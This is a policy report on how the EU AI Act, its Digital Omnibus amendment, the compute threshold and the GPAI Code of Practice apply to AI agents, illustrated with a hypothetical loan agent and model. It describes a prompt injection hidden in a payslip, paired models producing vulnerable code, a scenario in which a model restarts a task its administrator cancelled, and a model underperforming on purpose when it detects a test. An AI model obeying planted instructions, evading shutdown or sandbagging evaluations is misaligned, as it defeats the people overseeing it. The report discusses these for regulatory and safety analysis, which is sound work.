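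Agents also face a cybersecurity problem called prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. For example, an applicant could hide text in a payslip that instructs the agent to treat the stated income as verified. Article 15 contains a general duty to make systems resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use or performance, which seems broad enough to cover the payslip. Gardhouse and Oueslati object that the attacks the article names, such as data poisoning and adversarial examples, are older and more familiar threats, but Nannini and colleagues apply the general duty to prompt injection.

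They argue that the provider should enforce limits in the software that connects the model to its tools, because the model may not follow an instruction. The loan agent could have read-only access to the credit register and no access to the payment system. This would limit the damage from many attacks, but it wouldn't stop the doctored payslip, because the agent needs permission to recommend loans and the attacker only wants it to recommend one. According to a survey by Kim and colleagues, which Nannini and colleagues cite, current defences do not prevent attackers from misusing an agent's legitimate permissions, so the bank would have to rely on the loan officer to notice the attack.

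### Changes after the assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the requirements. A "substantial modification" can require a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines this as a change made after the system reaches the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A customer who makes such a change becomes the provider.

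Nannini and colleagues apply this definition to different ways an agent can change. The loan agent's choice of another tool from a documented list, or its use of something it learned earlier in the same session, is not a substantial modification if the vendor foresaw, tested and documented this behaviour. If the vendor lets the model keep learning from the bank's decisions, and the first assessment did not cover this, the resulting change may well be one.

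Gradual change is the hardest to classify. Suppose the agent keeps notes between applications, and after some months it has noted that self-employed people often send incomplete accounts. It starts asking them for more documents, and more of them abandon their applications. The bank now treats self-employed applicants differently, although nobody has updated the software.

New tools are easier to deal with because somebody has to connect them. If the bank links the agent to a service that analyses applicants' spending, the agent will rely on data that the vendor never tested. Unless the vendor planned for such a connection, the bank may well have made a substantial modification and become the provider. The vendor could reduce this risk for its customers by including more tools in the first assessment, but it would then have to test them all.

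The concept of substantial modification comes from general product law. Under the Commission's guide to EU product rules, a software update creates a new product if three conditions hold:

- The update changes the product's functions, type or performance in a way that the first risk assessment did not anticipate.
- It changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.
- Somebody makes the modified product available or puts it into service.

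Nannini and colleagues consider the mismatch between this test and agents the deepest structural tension in the current framework. The loan agent's notes grow a little each day, so there is no update to examine and no new sale. Nugteren makes the same criticism in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief for the Quebec AI institute Mila, and asks for guidance on when an agent's own learning requires a new assessment.

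Bristows suggests that the provider record the agent's tools, permissions, memory and behaviour at the time of the assessment, and later compare the live agent with that record. The comparison could show that the loan agent now asks self-employed applicants for more documents. A standard or Commission guidelines would still need to define how large a change must be before the law requires a new assessment.

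### Agents from several providers

The loan agent may also deal with agents that neither its vendor nor the bank controls. An applicant might use a personal finance assistant to fill in the form and answer the bank's questions. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, linked systems count as one if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose. Nugteren welcomes that rule but notes that it doesn't cover the risks of interactions between agents under separate control. The finance assistant probably isn't high-risk, so its provider has no duty to study how it affects loan decisions.

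The loan agent's vendor has such duties but limited means of fulfilling them. Article 9 requires it to analyse reasonably foreseeable risks. The vendor cannot test its agent against every assistant applicants might use. Nugteren suggests testing typical situations instead, such as conflicting instructions or a counterpart with opposing aims. As applicants' assistants become common, the vendor will find it harder to call the risks of interacting with them unforeseeable. Article 72(2) also requires the vendor to analyse interactions with other systems after the sale. However, the Act gives providers no mechanism for sharing their findings, so each sees only its own side of an interaction.

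Nugteren cites an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) to show that two safe models can be unsafe together. A combination of Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B produced vulnerable software in 43 per cent of cases, against less than 3 per cent for either model alone. The experiment shows that separate tests can miss a danger. But because it concerned adversaries who deliberately combine models, it gives little evidence of how often a bank's agent and an applicant's assistant would go wrong by accident.

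When something goes wrong, providers may not be able to work out which agent caused it. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents, which depends on someone being able to trace the incident to a system. Nugteren cites research by Zhang and colleagues (2025) on failures in groups of agents. The best automated method identified the responsible agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the step at which it failed in 14.2 per cent. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the logs and marked between 15 and 30 per cent of cases as uncertain. The experts had complete logs, whereas the loan agent's vendor would have only its own.

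Nugteren's remedies include verifiable identifiers for agents and logs detailed enough to reconstruct their exchanges. She wants pilots before anyone writes these ideas into standards, because the techniques are still at an early stage.

### The missing standards

Chapter III states its requirements in general terms and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is writing these standards with contributions from more than 1,000 experts. Following a standard creates a presumption of compliance only after the Commission has assessed the finished standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

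The committee has existed since June 2021. The Commission sent its first request for standards on 22 May 2023 and amended it in 2025, according to *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter from the European Ombudsman to the Commission's president. The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that the standards were still in development and that the Official Journal did not yet cite any. CEN and CENELEC were then aiming to finish in the last quarter of 2026. To save time, they planned to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a favourable vote at the public enquiry stage.

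None of the drafts that Nannini and colleagues examined uses "agent" as a formal category, but several cover matters that affect agents, as the table shows.

| Draft standard | Articles of the Act | Relevance to agents |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (prEN 18286) | 17 | Monitoring after sale, which could help to detect drift |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | 9 | Autonomy and adaptiveness as factors in the risk analysis |
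| Trustworthiness, part 1 (prEN 18229-1) | 12 to 14 | Logging, transparency and forms of human oversight |
| Trustworthiness, part 2 (prEN 18229-2) | 15 | Tests of accuracy and robustness |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | 15 | Limits on what a system may do with its tools |
| Datasets (prEN 18284) and bias (prEN 18283) | 10 | Training and test data, and tests for bias |

The cybersecurity draft comes closest to a rule for agents. According to Nannini and colleagues, it includes the example of an email agent that needs permission to read messages but does not need permission to send or delete them, and it lists open-ended code execution as a risk. All the drafts except the one on quality management were still confidential in early 2026, so outsiders could not judge how well they dealt with agents. Reviewers had submitted more than 400 requests to reconsider the risk management draft alone.

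International standards do not fill the gap. A cybersecurity guide from the standards bodies ISO and IEC covers prompt injection and attackers who gain extra permissions through chains of tools, but it contains no testable requirements and creates no presumption of compliance. Their draft guidance on human oversight assumes a system that presents separate outputs to a reviewer, whereas the loan agent sends emails between reviews.

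Gardhouse and Oueslati want the European standards to explain how providers can ensure human oversight of an agent that acts autonomously, and how providers should manage data when the agent keeps collecting personal information in different contexts. They also want the standards to explain how accuracy, consistency and robustness apply to open-ended tasks.

Proposals for checks based on the risk of each action already provide much of the answer on oversight. The data question is harder because the Act's data rules are written for a finite dataset that the provider can examine before deployment, but the loan agent reads new bank statements every day and may keep notes on them. Accuracy is the least ready for a standard because researchers do not yet have good tests for it.

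Gardhouse and Oueslati ask the European Commission to ensure that the standards committee, JTC 21, addresses agents explicitly, but the Commission may not be able to do so. It told the Ombudsman that its officials attend JTC 21 as observers and that it cannot interfere with the technical content of standards. But it decides which standards to request and whether to accept them, so an explicit request for standards on agents would be its clearest way to influence their content.

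Critics have also questioned who writes the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work and that the public could not see whom the experts represented. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. Two days later, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho nevertheless called for more openness. The complaint matters for agents because the standards committee will help decide how much of an agent's work people have to check, and some of the affected companies sell agents.

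### The Digital Omnibus

The EU responded to the missing standards by postponing the high-risk requirements. The European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) on 19 November 2025. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026, Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June and the Council did so on 29 June. The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk requirements were originally due to apply.

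The preamble attributes the postponement to the late standards and guidance and to member states' delay in setting up national authorities. The requirements now apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Annex III includes credit assessment, so the loan agent's vendor has sixteen more months to comply.

The vendor may also have gained a lasting exemption. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act does not apply to a high-risk system that is already on the market on the new date unless its design later changes significantly. The preamble extends this to further copies of the same type and model. If the vendor sells its first loan agent in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting the requirements. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030.

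This exemption raises the problem of gradual change again. A new underlying model would probably count as a significant change in design, but notes that the agent accumulates while working at a bank probably would not, even if they changed its decisions more. Most agents may not stay exempt for long, since vendors update them often, but the exemption gives vendors a reason to put their products on the market before December 2027 and to describe later updates as minor.

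The Omnibus did not change Articles 12, 14 or 15, or the definition of substantial modification. The regulation as adopted mentions agents only once, in a new list of codes for the independent bodies that assess some high-risk systems. Code AIH 0401 covers "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". These bodies use the codes to specify which technologies they are applying to assess, so the entry places no duty on anyone who sells an agent.

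The code for agents is also not well drafted, because it overlaps with AIH 0301, the code for systems built on general-purpose models, which most agents run on. The list of codes will rarely matter for the loan agent, because biometric systems are the only Annex III use that can currently require an independent assessment. The Commission can now quickly change how assessors classify agents by updating the codes through a delegated act, but it has no equally quick way to change what Article 14 requires of agents.

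Legislators used the Omnibus to add new bans where they saw an urgent problem. The ban on "nudification" systems, which create realistic intimate images of people without their consent, has applied since 2 December 2026, along with a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if it sells a system for that purpose. Whatever the system's stated purpose, the provider also breaks the ban if the design makes such images a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures. A similar rule could have required safeguards in general-purpose agents that can readily rank job applicants or assess borrowers, but the Omnibus contains no such rule.

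The Omnibus also changed who supervises some agents. The AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for a provider whose system runs on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, such as a model developer that sells its own loan agent. National authorities still supervise the banks that use that agent, as well as any vendor that builds the same product on another company's model. They also generally supervise a bank that builds both the model and the agent, because the law makes an exception for financial institutions.

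For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can demand information, inspect premises, make a company's commitments binding and impose fines. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months. The Office also receives reports of serious incidents involving the high-risk systems it supervises. This partly solves a problem Nugteren describes, in which reports about a model go to the AI Office and reports about the system built on it go to a national authority. The split remains when different companies provide the model and the system.

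### What the postponement gains and costs

Without the postponement, the loan agent's vendor would have had to decide for itself what Articles 12, 14 and 15 require of an agent, and authorities in different countries might have disagreed with its answer. Some authorities were not yet in place, so enforcement would probably have been patchy. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reports that banks welcomed the extra time.

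The postponement leaves people with less protection if high-risk agents assess them before December 2027. Until then, a bank can use the loan agent without meeting the Act's requirements for logs, human oversight or protection against prompt injection. Data protection law and the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance still apply, but they do not replace all of these duties. Nannini and colleagues' legal objection to high-risk agents with untraceable drift is based on the postponed requirements, so it will not bar such a loan agent from the market before December 2027.

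In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticises the Omnibus because she thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and Brussels has "only bought (itself) more time". She wants lighter requirements, whereas Gardhouse and Oueslati want requirements that deal with agents more specifically. The Omnibus does little to meet either demand because it leaves the main requirements for logging, oversight and accuracy unchanged.

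The delay will help most if the standards bodies use it to address agents. In early 2026 they planned to finish the existing drafts quickly, and publishing six of them straight after the enquiry vote would leave less opportunity to add new material. The Omnibus requires the Commission to request further standards without undue delay, but these are meant to help companies comply with the AI Act and other product laws at the same time. The pilots that Nugteren wants could run in national sandboxes, which must be operating by 2 August 2027, or in a sandbox that the AI Office may now set up.

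By 2 September 2027, three months before the requirements reach the loan agent, the Commission must also publish guidance on monitoring systems after sale. That guidance could explain how a provider should detect drift and when it should reassess an agent. The Commission must write guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 too, but the Omnibus sets no deadline for them. The new dates for the requirements do not depend on whether the standards are ready. If the standards are late again, vendors will have to comply without them unless Parliament and the Council agree to another postponement.

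## The EU's 10^25 computing threshold and the power to change it

The AI Act's high-risk requirements depend on the purpose a vendor sells an agent for. The Act also regulates the general-purpose model inside the agent, whatever the agent's purpose, and places the heaviest duties on providers of models with systemic risk. Whether a model counts as one depends mainly on how much computing its developer used to train it.

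### How a model enters the systemic-risk class

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts.

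The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the presumption works. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that its model will reach it, which can be before training ends. The provider may argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but it must supply the evidence. The Commission strongly advises providers to include other information that bears on the model's capabilities, such as the tools they expect the model to use.

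On a literal reading of Article 51, a model that matches the most advanced ones belongs in the systemic-risk class however little computing went into it. But under the guidelines, a provider must notify the Commission only if its model crosses the 10^25 threshold or if it substantially modifies a model already in the class. A capable model trained with less computing will therefore probably escape the extra duties unless the Commission designates it.

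Annex XIII contains the criteria for designation. The list on Prighter's *Annex XIII* page begins with the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page adds the number of users, the model's level of autonomy and scalability, and "the tools it has access to". In its answer about agents, the Commission says autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation.

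Designation applies to the model, so its developer takes on the duties even if another company built the agent. The criterion about tools is awkward to apply because the software around a model determines which tools it can reach, and that software may belong to a customer. The Commission could address this by testing the model with commonly available tools. A designated provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

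### The arithmetic for a model and an agent

A hypothetical language model called Heron has 200 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its developer first trains it to predict text (pretraining), then has it attempt tasks and rewards successful attempts (reinforcement learning). The developer measures the text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

The Commission's guidelines approximate training compute for many large language models as C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Generating a token takes about 2 × P operations, since the model only has to run forwards. The table applies these formulas to Heron.

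| Stage | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 6.5 trillion tokens | 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (6.5 × 10^12) | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| Generating 1 trillion tokens of attempts for reinforcement learning | 2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^12 | 0.4 × 10^24 |
| Updating the model on those attempts | 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^12 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Total training compute | | 9.4 × 10^24 |
| Adding a browser and a command line | No training | 0 |

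Heron is 6 per cent below the threshold. The second row counts towards the total because the guidelines include the computing used to generate private training data, even data that the developer later discards. The guidelines also accept estimates with an error margin of 30 per cent, so Heron's developer could in good faith report a figure below the threshold when the true figure is as high as 1.2 × 10^25.

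Suppose the developer first sells Heron as a chatbot. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 4 × 10^14 operations. The developer then connects Heron to a browser and a command line and lets it generate 500,000 tokens on each task, which takes 2 × 10^17 operations, or 500 times as many. Heron can now look up documentation, write a program, run it and correct the errors. Fifty million such tasks would use 10^25 operations, but none of this is training, so the total that counts toward the threshold is still 9.4 × 10^24.

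Heron's computing total rises if its developer trains it to use the tools better. The Commission treats further development by the same provider as part of the same model's life, so the computing adds up. Reinforcement learning on another 500 billion tokens of attempts would add 0.8 × 10^24 operations and take Heron to 1.02 × 10^25, and its developer would then have to notify the Commission. The threshold can therefore cover a model trained heavily to act as an agent, but it doesn't cover the same model if it is only connected to tools.

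### Compute as a proxy for capability

Real models show the same effect. In 2025, writers from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter published a joint critique of training compute as a regulatory measure. They write that when the EU drafted the Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, and more pretraining reliably produced a more capable model. They argue that this relationship has weakened for three reasons.

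One is that some training improves a model much more per operation than other training. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while o1-high scored 77 per cent. The paper suggests that OpenAI made o1 by giving GPT-4o extra training in reasoning, which probably took less than 10 per cent of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. This is an estimate because OpenAI has not published the figures. Some of the gain also came from letting o1 reason for longer before it answered.

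Developers also use computing that the legal total leaves out. In distillation, a small model is trained to imitate a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, which predates the current generation of models, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 per cent of the computing. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider need not count the computing used to train the teacher, or to train the reward models that score attempts during reinforcement learning. If Heron had been distilled from a teacher trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, Heron could still be below the threshold.

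The remaining reason is the use of tools and extra computing after training. The paper notes that OpenAI's o3 does significantly better with tools, although its training compute is the same, and that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, makes the underlying model far more capable at programming. This objection is the most serious one for agents because measuring training compute more accurately would not resolve it. Even a perfect record of Heron's training would give the same compute figure for the chatbot and the agent.

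The joint critique nevertheless defends compute as a first filter. Developers budget most of it before training begins, auditors can check it afterwards, and the figures are comparable between companies. The most capable models will probably continue to come from the developers that spend the most on computing. A threshold can therefore select models that deserve a closer look, even if it gives little information about what each one can do. The European Commission's guidelines give a similar justification for using compute to identify general-purpose models, calling it "an imperfect proxy" but the most suitable approach at present.

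This defence works well for the largest models, and many of the leading agents probably run on models above 10^25. It also works for a weak model that exceeds the threshold, because the provider can ask the Commission to release it from the class. It is less convincing for Heron. A first filter needs a second check for the models it misses, and in the AI Act that check is designation by the Commission.

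### A firm that turns a model into an agent

Many companies that sell agents build on someone else's model. The guidelines set two more computing thresholds for deciding whether such a company itself becomes the provider of a general-purpose model.

The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers typically use about that much computing to train a model with a billion parameters. These criteria are only an indication. A model trained with 10^24 operations that can only play chess is not general-purpose, and an unusually versatile model below the 10^23 threshold can be.

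A company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Suppose a software firm downloads Heron and fine-tunes it on 40 billion tokens of recorded office work to teach it to operate email, calendars and spreadsheets. This takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^10) = 4.8 × 10^22 operations, or about half a per cent of Heron's training compute, while the one-third threshold is 3.1 × 10^24. The firm therefore does not become the provider of a model, though it is the provider of the agent as an AI system.

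The result can change if Heron's developer keeps the model's training compute secret and the firm cannot estimate it. The guidelines then use a fixed threshold of a third of 10^25 operations if the original model has systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 if it does not. Heron is below the systemic-risk threshold, so the lower number applies. The firm used 4.8 × 10^22 operations, which is more than a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22), so it becomes a provider. If it had used the same amount of compute to fine-tune a systemic-risk model whose training compute was undisclosed, it would have been far below the limit.

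The Commission probably did not intend the stricter rule to apply to smaller models. The consequences for the firm are modest, since its documentation, copyright policy and summary of training content need to cover only the modification. A firm that exceeded the limit with a systemic-risk model would face much greater consequences, because the modified model would also be classed as systemic-risk and the firm would have to notify the Commission.

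The guidelines justify the one-third rule by saying that a modification of that size should significantly change the model. Much smaller ones can too. Epoch AI's joint critique cites DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which improved from 10 to 71 per cent on a mathematics competition during reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much computing as the original pretraining. DeepSeek trained both models, but an outside firm doing the same would have stayed below the one-third threshold. The Commission says that few modifications may currently meet its criterion, but it expects more to do so as companies spend more on them.

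A firm that only connects Heron to tools uses no training compute, so it cannot meet the criterion. In April 2025, before the guidelines came out, Kumar and Manning (2025) suggested in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that the duties might extend to companies that add software around a model. The guidelines leave a little room for that reading, because their underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third rule is only an indication of such a change. However, a company that follows the one-third rule has no reason to think that adding a browser makes it a model provider.

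### How many models will cross the line

The Commission has also faced pressure because too many models may end up above the threshold. Kumar and Manning reported estimates that about 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 operations by April 2025. They forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. They projected the world's total computing for AI, assumed that 30 to 40 per cent would go into training models for release, and divided that share among large and small models as it was divided from 2017 to 2023.

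The Act may cover fewer models than forecast, because some developers will not offer their models in the EU and some image and video models may not count as general-purpose. It may also cover more, because the forecast relies on a database of notable models and leaves out companies that modify them.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) focuses on a higher threshold, 10^26 operations. Its median projection was about 30 models by the start of 2027 (with a range of roughly 10 to 80) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to handle many models or raise their thresholds over time.

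The EU has not raised its threshold since then. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 in the following months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold. The observers' expectation is consistent with the forecasts, but it is not a count of models that have passed 10^25.

A higher threshold would let the AI Office concentrate on fewer models, but it could also exclude the models behind today's agents. Kumar and Manning reported estimates that only two publicly available models had passed 10^26 operations by April 2025. They also examine a relative threshold, which would cover models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year, giving a regulator a much steadier workload. But if the largest run used 5 × 10^26 operations,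 the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, more than five times Heron's figure. Neither change would help the Commission identify a smaller model that becomes powerful through its tools.

### The powers to adapt the Act

The Commission could do more than change the threshold, because the AI Act gives it five powers to adopt delegated acts that are relevant to agents or the models inside them.

| Power | What the Commission can change | A possible use for agents |
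|---|---|---|
| Article 7 | The high-risk uses in Annex III | Add a use for which companies sell agents, within the eight existing areas |
| Article 51(3) | The 10^25 threshold, and the benchmarks and indicators for high-impact capabilities | Add a test of how well a model completes long tasks with tools |
| Article 52(4) | The criteria for designation in Annex XIII | Specify how much autonomy justifies designation |
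| Article 53(5) | The methods for measuring and calculating items in a model's documentation, such as computing and energy use | Make figures for reinforcement learning comparable |
| Article 53(6) | The contents of the documentation for authorities and for companies that build on the model | Require test results with tools as well as without them |

*The AI Act*, an overview of the Act's implementation (Mohrs and Zenner, 2024), also lists the Commission's power to change the conditions under which a system on the high-risk list can claim an exception. The Commission could use this power to exclude agents from an exception, or to write a clearer exception for the minor tasks they perform.

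Article 51(3) looks like the most useful of these powers for Heron. The European Commission could keep 10^25 and add a benchmark for autonomous work, so that a model with a high score would belong to the class even if its training used less computing. In a published set of answers, the Commission mentions adjusting the threshold or adding others. Any new test would have to specify which tools a model gets and how long it may run, since both affect the score.

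Article 7 is harder to use. To add a use, the Commission must show that the use is at least as risky as those already on the list, so it cannot add one merely because the technology is new. To remove a use, it must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removal would not lower the overall level of protection.

Under Article 97, Parliament and the Council can block a delegated act within three months, or six with an extension, but they cannot rewrite it. The Commission largely controls when the procedure starts, because Article 51(3) requires it to act "when necessary" and sets no date. The Digital Omnibus added a power to limit some high-risk requirements where product safety law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission does have a deadline for adopting those acts, 2 August 2027, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* page.

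### Whether the Commission has used them

The Commission appears not to have used any of the five powers by 5 December 2026. The official evidence is clearest for the computing threshold, because the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still had the original figure in Article 51.

The Commission has been able to designate models since 2 August 2025, but it also appears not to have designated any for autonomy or tool use. No official statement confirms this, so the conclusion rests on the lack of any announcement. The AI Office has used other powers over model providers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates its first formal requests to 24 August 2026, but a request for information does not place a provider's model in the systemic-risk class.

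The Commission's priorities are part of the explanation. According to Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, an internal document from early 2026 put procedural rules for enforcement first and gave lower priority to the criteria for designating systemic-risk models and the method for estimating energy use. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises the same report, lists a review of the computing threshold among the priorities. It adds that the lower-priority measures might still follow that year.

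Unfortunately for agents, the Commission chose to review the computing threshold, which does not account for tools, and put off the criteria that explicitly mention them. It may have had practical reasons, since a number is easier to revise than a definition of autonomy, and enforcement was due to begin that August. Even so, Bertuzzi found in April that the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold either. He described the issue as an early test of whether the Act can keep up with the market while remaining predictable for companies.

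The reasons for leaving the high-risk list unchanged are better documented because Article 112 requires a yearly review. According to the European Commission's *Article 112* page, that review covers the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices, with no mention of the computing threshold. A wider evaluation, which can consider new areas for the high-risk list, is due by 2 August 2028.

The European Commission's first yearly review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), is dated 20 May 2026, more than 21 months after the Act entered into force. Many member states told the Commission that they saw no need to amend the high-risk list. They generally considered changes premature because the high-risk rules did not yet apply and the classification guidelines were unfinished. In a public consultation with 547 responses, about a fifth of respondents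 suggested new uses or areas.

The Commission marked several of the suggestions for monitoring, including AI companions, tenant screening and debt collection. One member state proposed a ban on AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware, which would matter for agents that can carry out cyberattacks. The Commission thought other EU laws covered this risk sufficiently, but it marked the proposal for monitoring too.

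Member states reasonably wanted experience with the rules before changing them, but the evidence was already old when the review appeared. The Commission had met with member states in May and June 2025 and closed the public consultation that July. Its search of a database of 3,791 reported AI incidents covered the period up to 31 May 2025, four months after OpenAI released Operator.

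## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models

The computing threshold determines which model providers have extra duties for systemic risk. Article 55 of the AI Act states those duties only briefly, and the voluntary code of practice explains how providers can fulfil them. The code deals with agents more directly than the Act does, but it applies to companies that make models, not to those that build agents on them.

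### Drafting, signatories and legal effect

Under Article 56, the AI Office encourages and facilitates codes of practice. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the Code for general-purpose models, according to the announcement *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), a guide by the law firm Freshfields, dates the first three drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the board of member-state representatives later confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

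The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, while the Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Nine of the experts led the work on that chapter. Its chairs were Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio, both AI researchers, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

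In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek were not on the list.

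Signing the Code changes how a company can show that it fulfils its duties under the Act, but not the duties themselves. A signatory may rely on the Code, and the Commission then focuses on checking whether the company follows it. However, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

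A company that does not sign the Code must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) suggests comparing those measures with the Code's in a gap analysis. The company can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. A signatory may withdraw at any time but would then be in the same position.

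The AI Act duties that the Code covers already apply, but providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### The provisions on agents

The Safety and Security chapter covers models, not AI systems, but one of its recitals says that the assessment of a model should include, as far as reasonably foreseeable, the system architecture, the other software around the model and the computing power available when it runs. For an agent, this includes the scaffolding and tools, which the 10^25 threshold leaves out.

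In its answer about agents, the European Commission lists the provisions that it considers relevant. The table explains them.

| Provision | Subject | Effect on a signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix 1.3.1, point 5 | The model's ability to operate autonomously | Must consider it as a possible source of systemic risk |
| Appendix 1.3.1, point 7 | Its ability to plan, forecast or strategise over a long period | Must consider it |
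| Appendix 1.3.3, point 1 | Its access to tools, other AI systems, computing power or physical systems | Must consider it |
| Appendix 1.3.3, point 4 | The level of human oversight, including how autonomously the model works | Must consider it |
| Appendix 1.3.3, point 12 | Its interactions with other AI models and systems | Must consider them |
| Appendix 3.2, second paragraph | Tests that match the tools and scaffolding people are likely to use, and the skills of likely attackers | Must run such tests |
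| Measure 5.1, point 7 | Safeguards for groups of agents, such as ways to identify models, communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents | May choose them, since they are only examples |

Appendix 1.3.1 of the code covers a model's capabilities, or what it can do, and Appendix 1.3.3 covers its affordances, or what its surroundings allow it to do. A chatbot and an agent built on the same model may have the same capabilities, but the agent has more affordances because it can open files or run commands.

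The Commission's list omits the ability to use tools. The full text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page includes it among the capabilities in Appendix 1.3.1, with "computer use" as an example. A further list covers tendencies in a model's behaviour, including resisting changes to its goals, colluding with other AI systems and coming into conflict with them.

### An agentic model under the Code

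Suppose the developer of Heron, a hypothetical model, has signed the Code and trains a new version to use a browser and a command line. The extra training takes Heron just above the threshold, so the developer notifies the Commission. The developer plans to keep this version on its own servers and sell access to it.

The developer must have an approved Safety and Security Framework within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before the release. The framework sets out how the developer assesses systemic risks, who is responsible for them and what safeguards each level of risk requires. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy.

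The developer then identifies the systemic risks of the new version. Every signatory must examine four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The developer has to write scenarios for each risk. In one loss-of-control scenario, an administrator cancels a long task and Heron uses its command line to restart it on another server. The chatbot version could not do this because it cannot run commands.

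Next, the developer tests how likely such scenarios are. Appendix 3.2 requires it to give Heron tools and scaffolding equivalent to those in the products it plans or is considering. The tests must also cover how companies already use similar models, if the developer knows of those uses and cannot rule them out for Heron. Asking Heron in a chat window whether it would restart a cancelled task would not be enough, and neither would stopping each test after 1,000 tokens if customers will let the agent generate 500,000.

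The tests must also minimise the risk that Heron hides its abilities, for example by performing badly on purpose when it detects a test. Qualified outside evaluators must also test Heron, unless the developer searches for them in time and finds none, or Heron is at least as safe as a model that already meets the Code's criteria for comparison. The Code treats 20 working days as an appropriate minimum for the evaluation team's work for most risks and evaluation methods.

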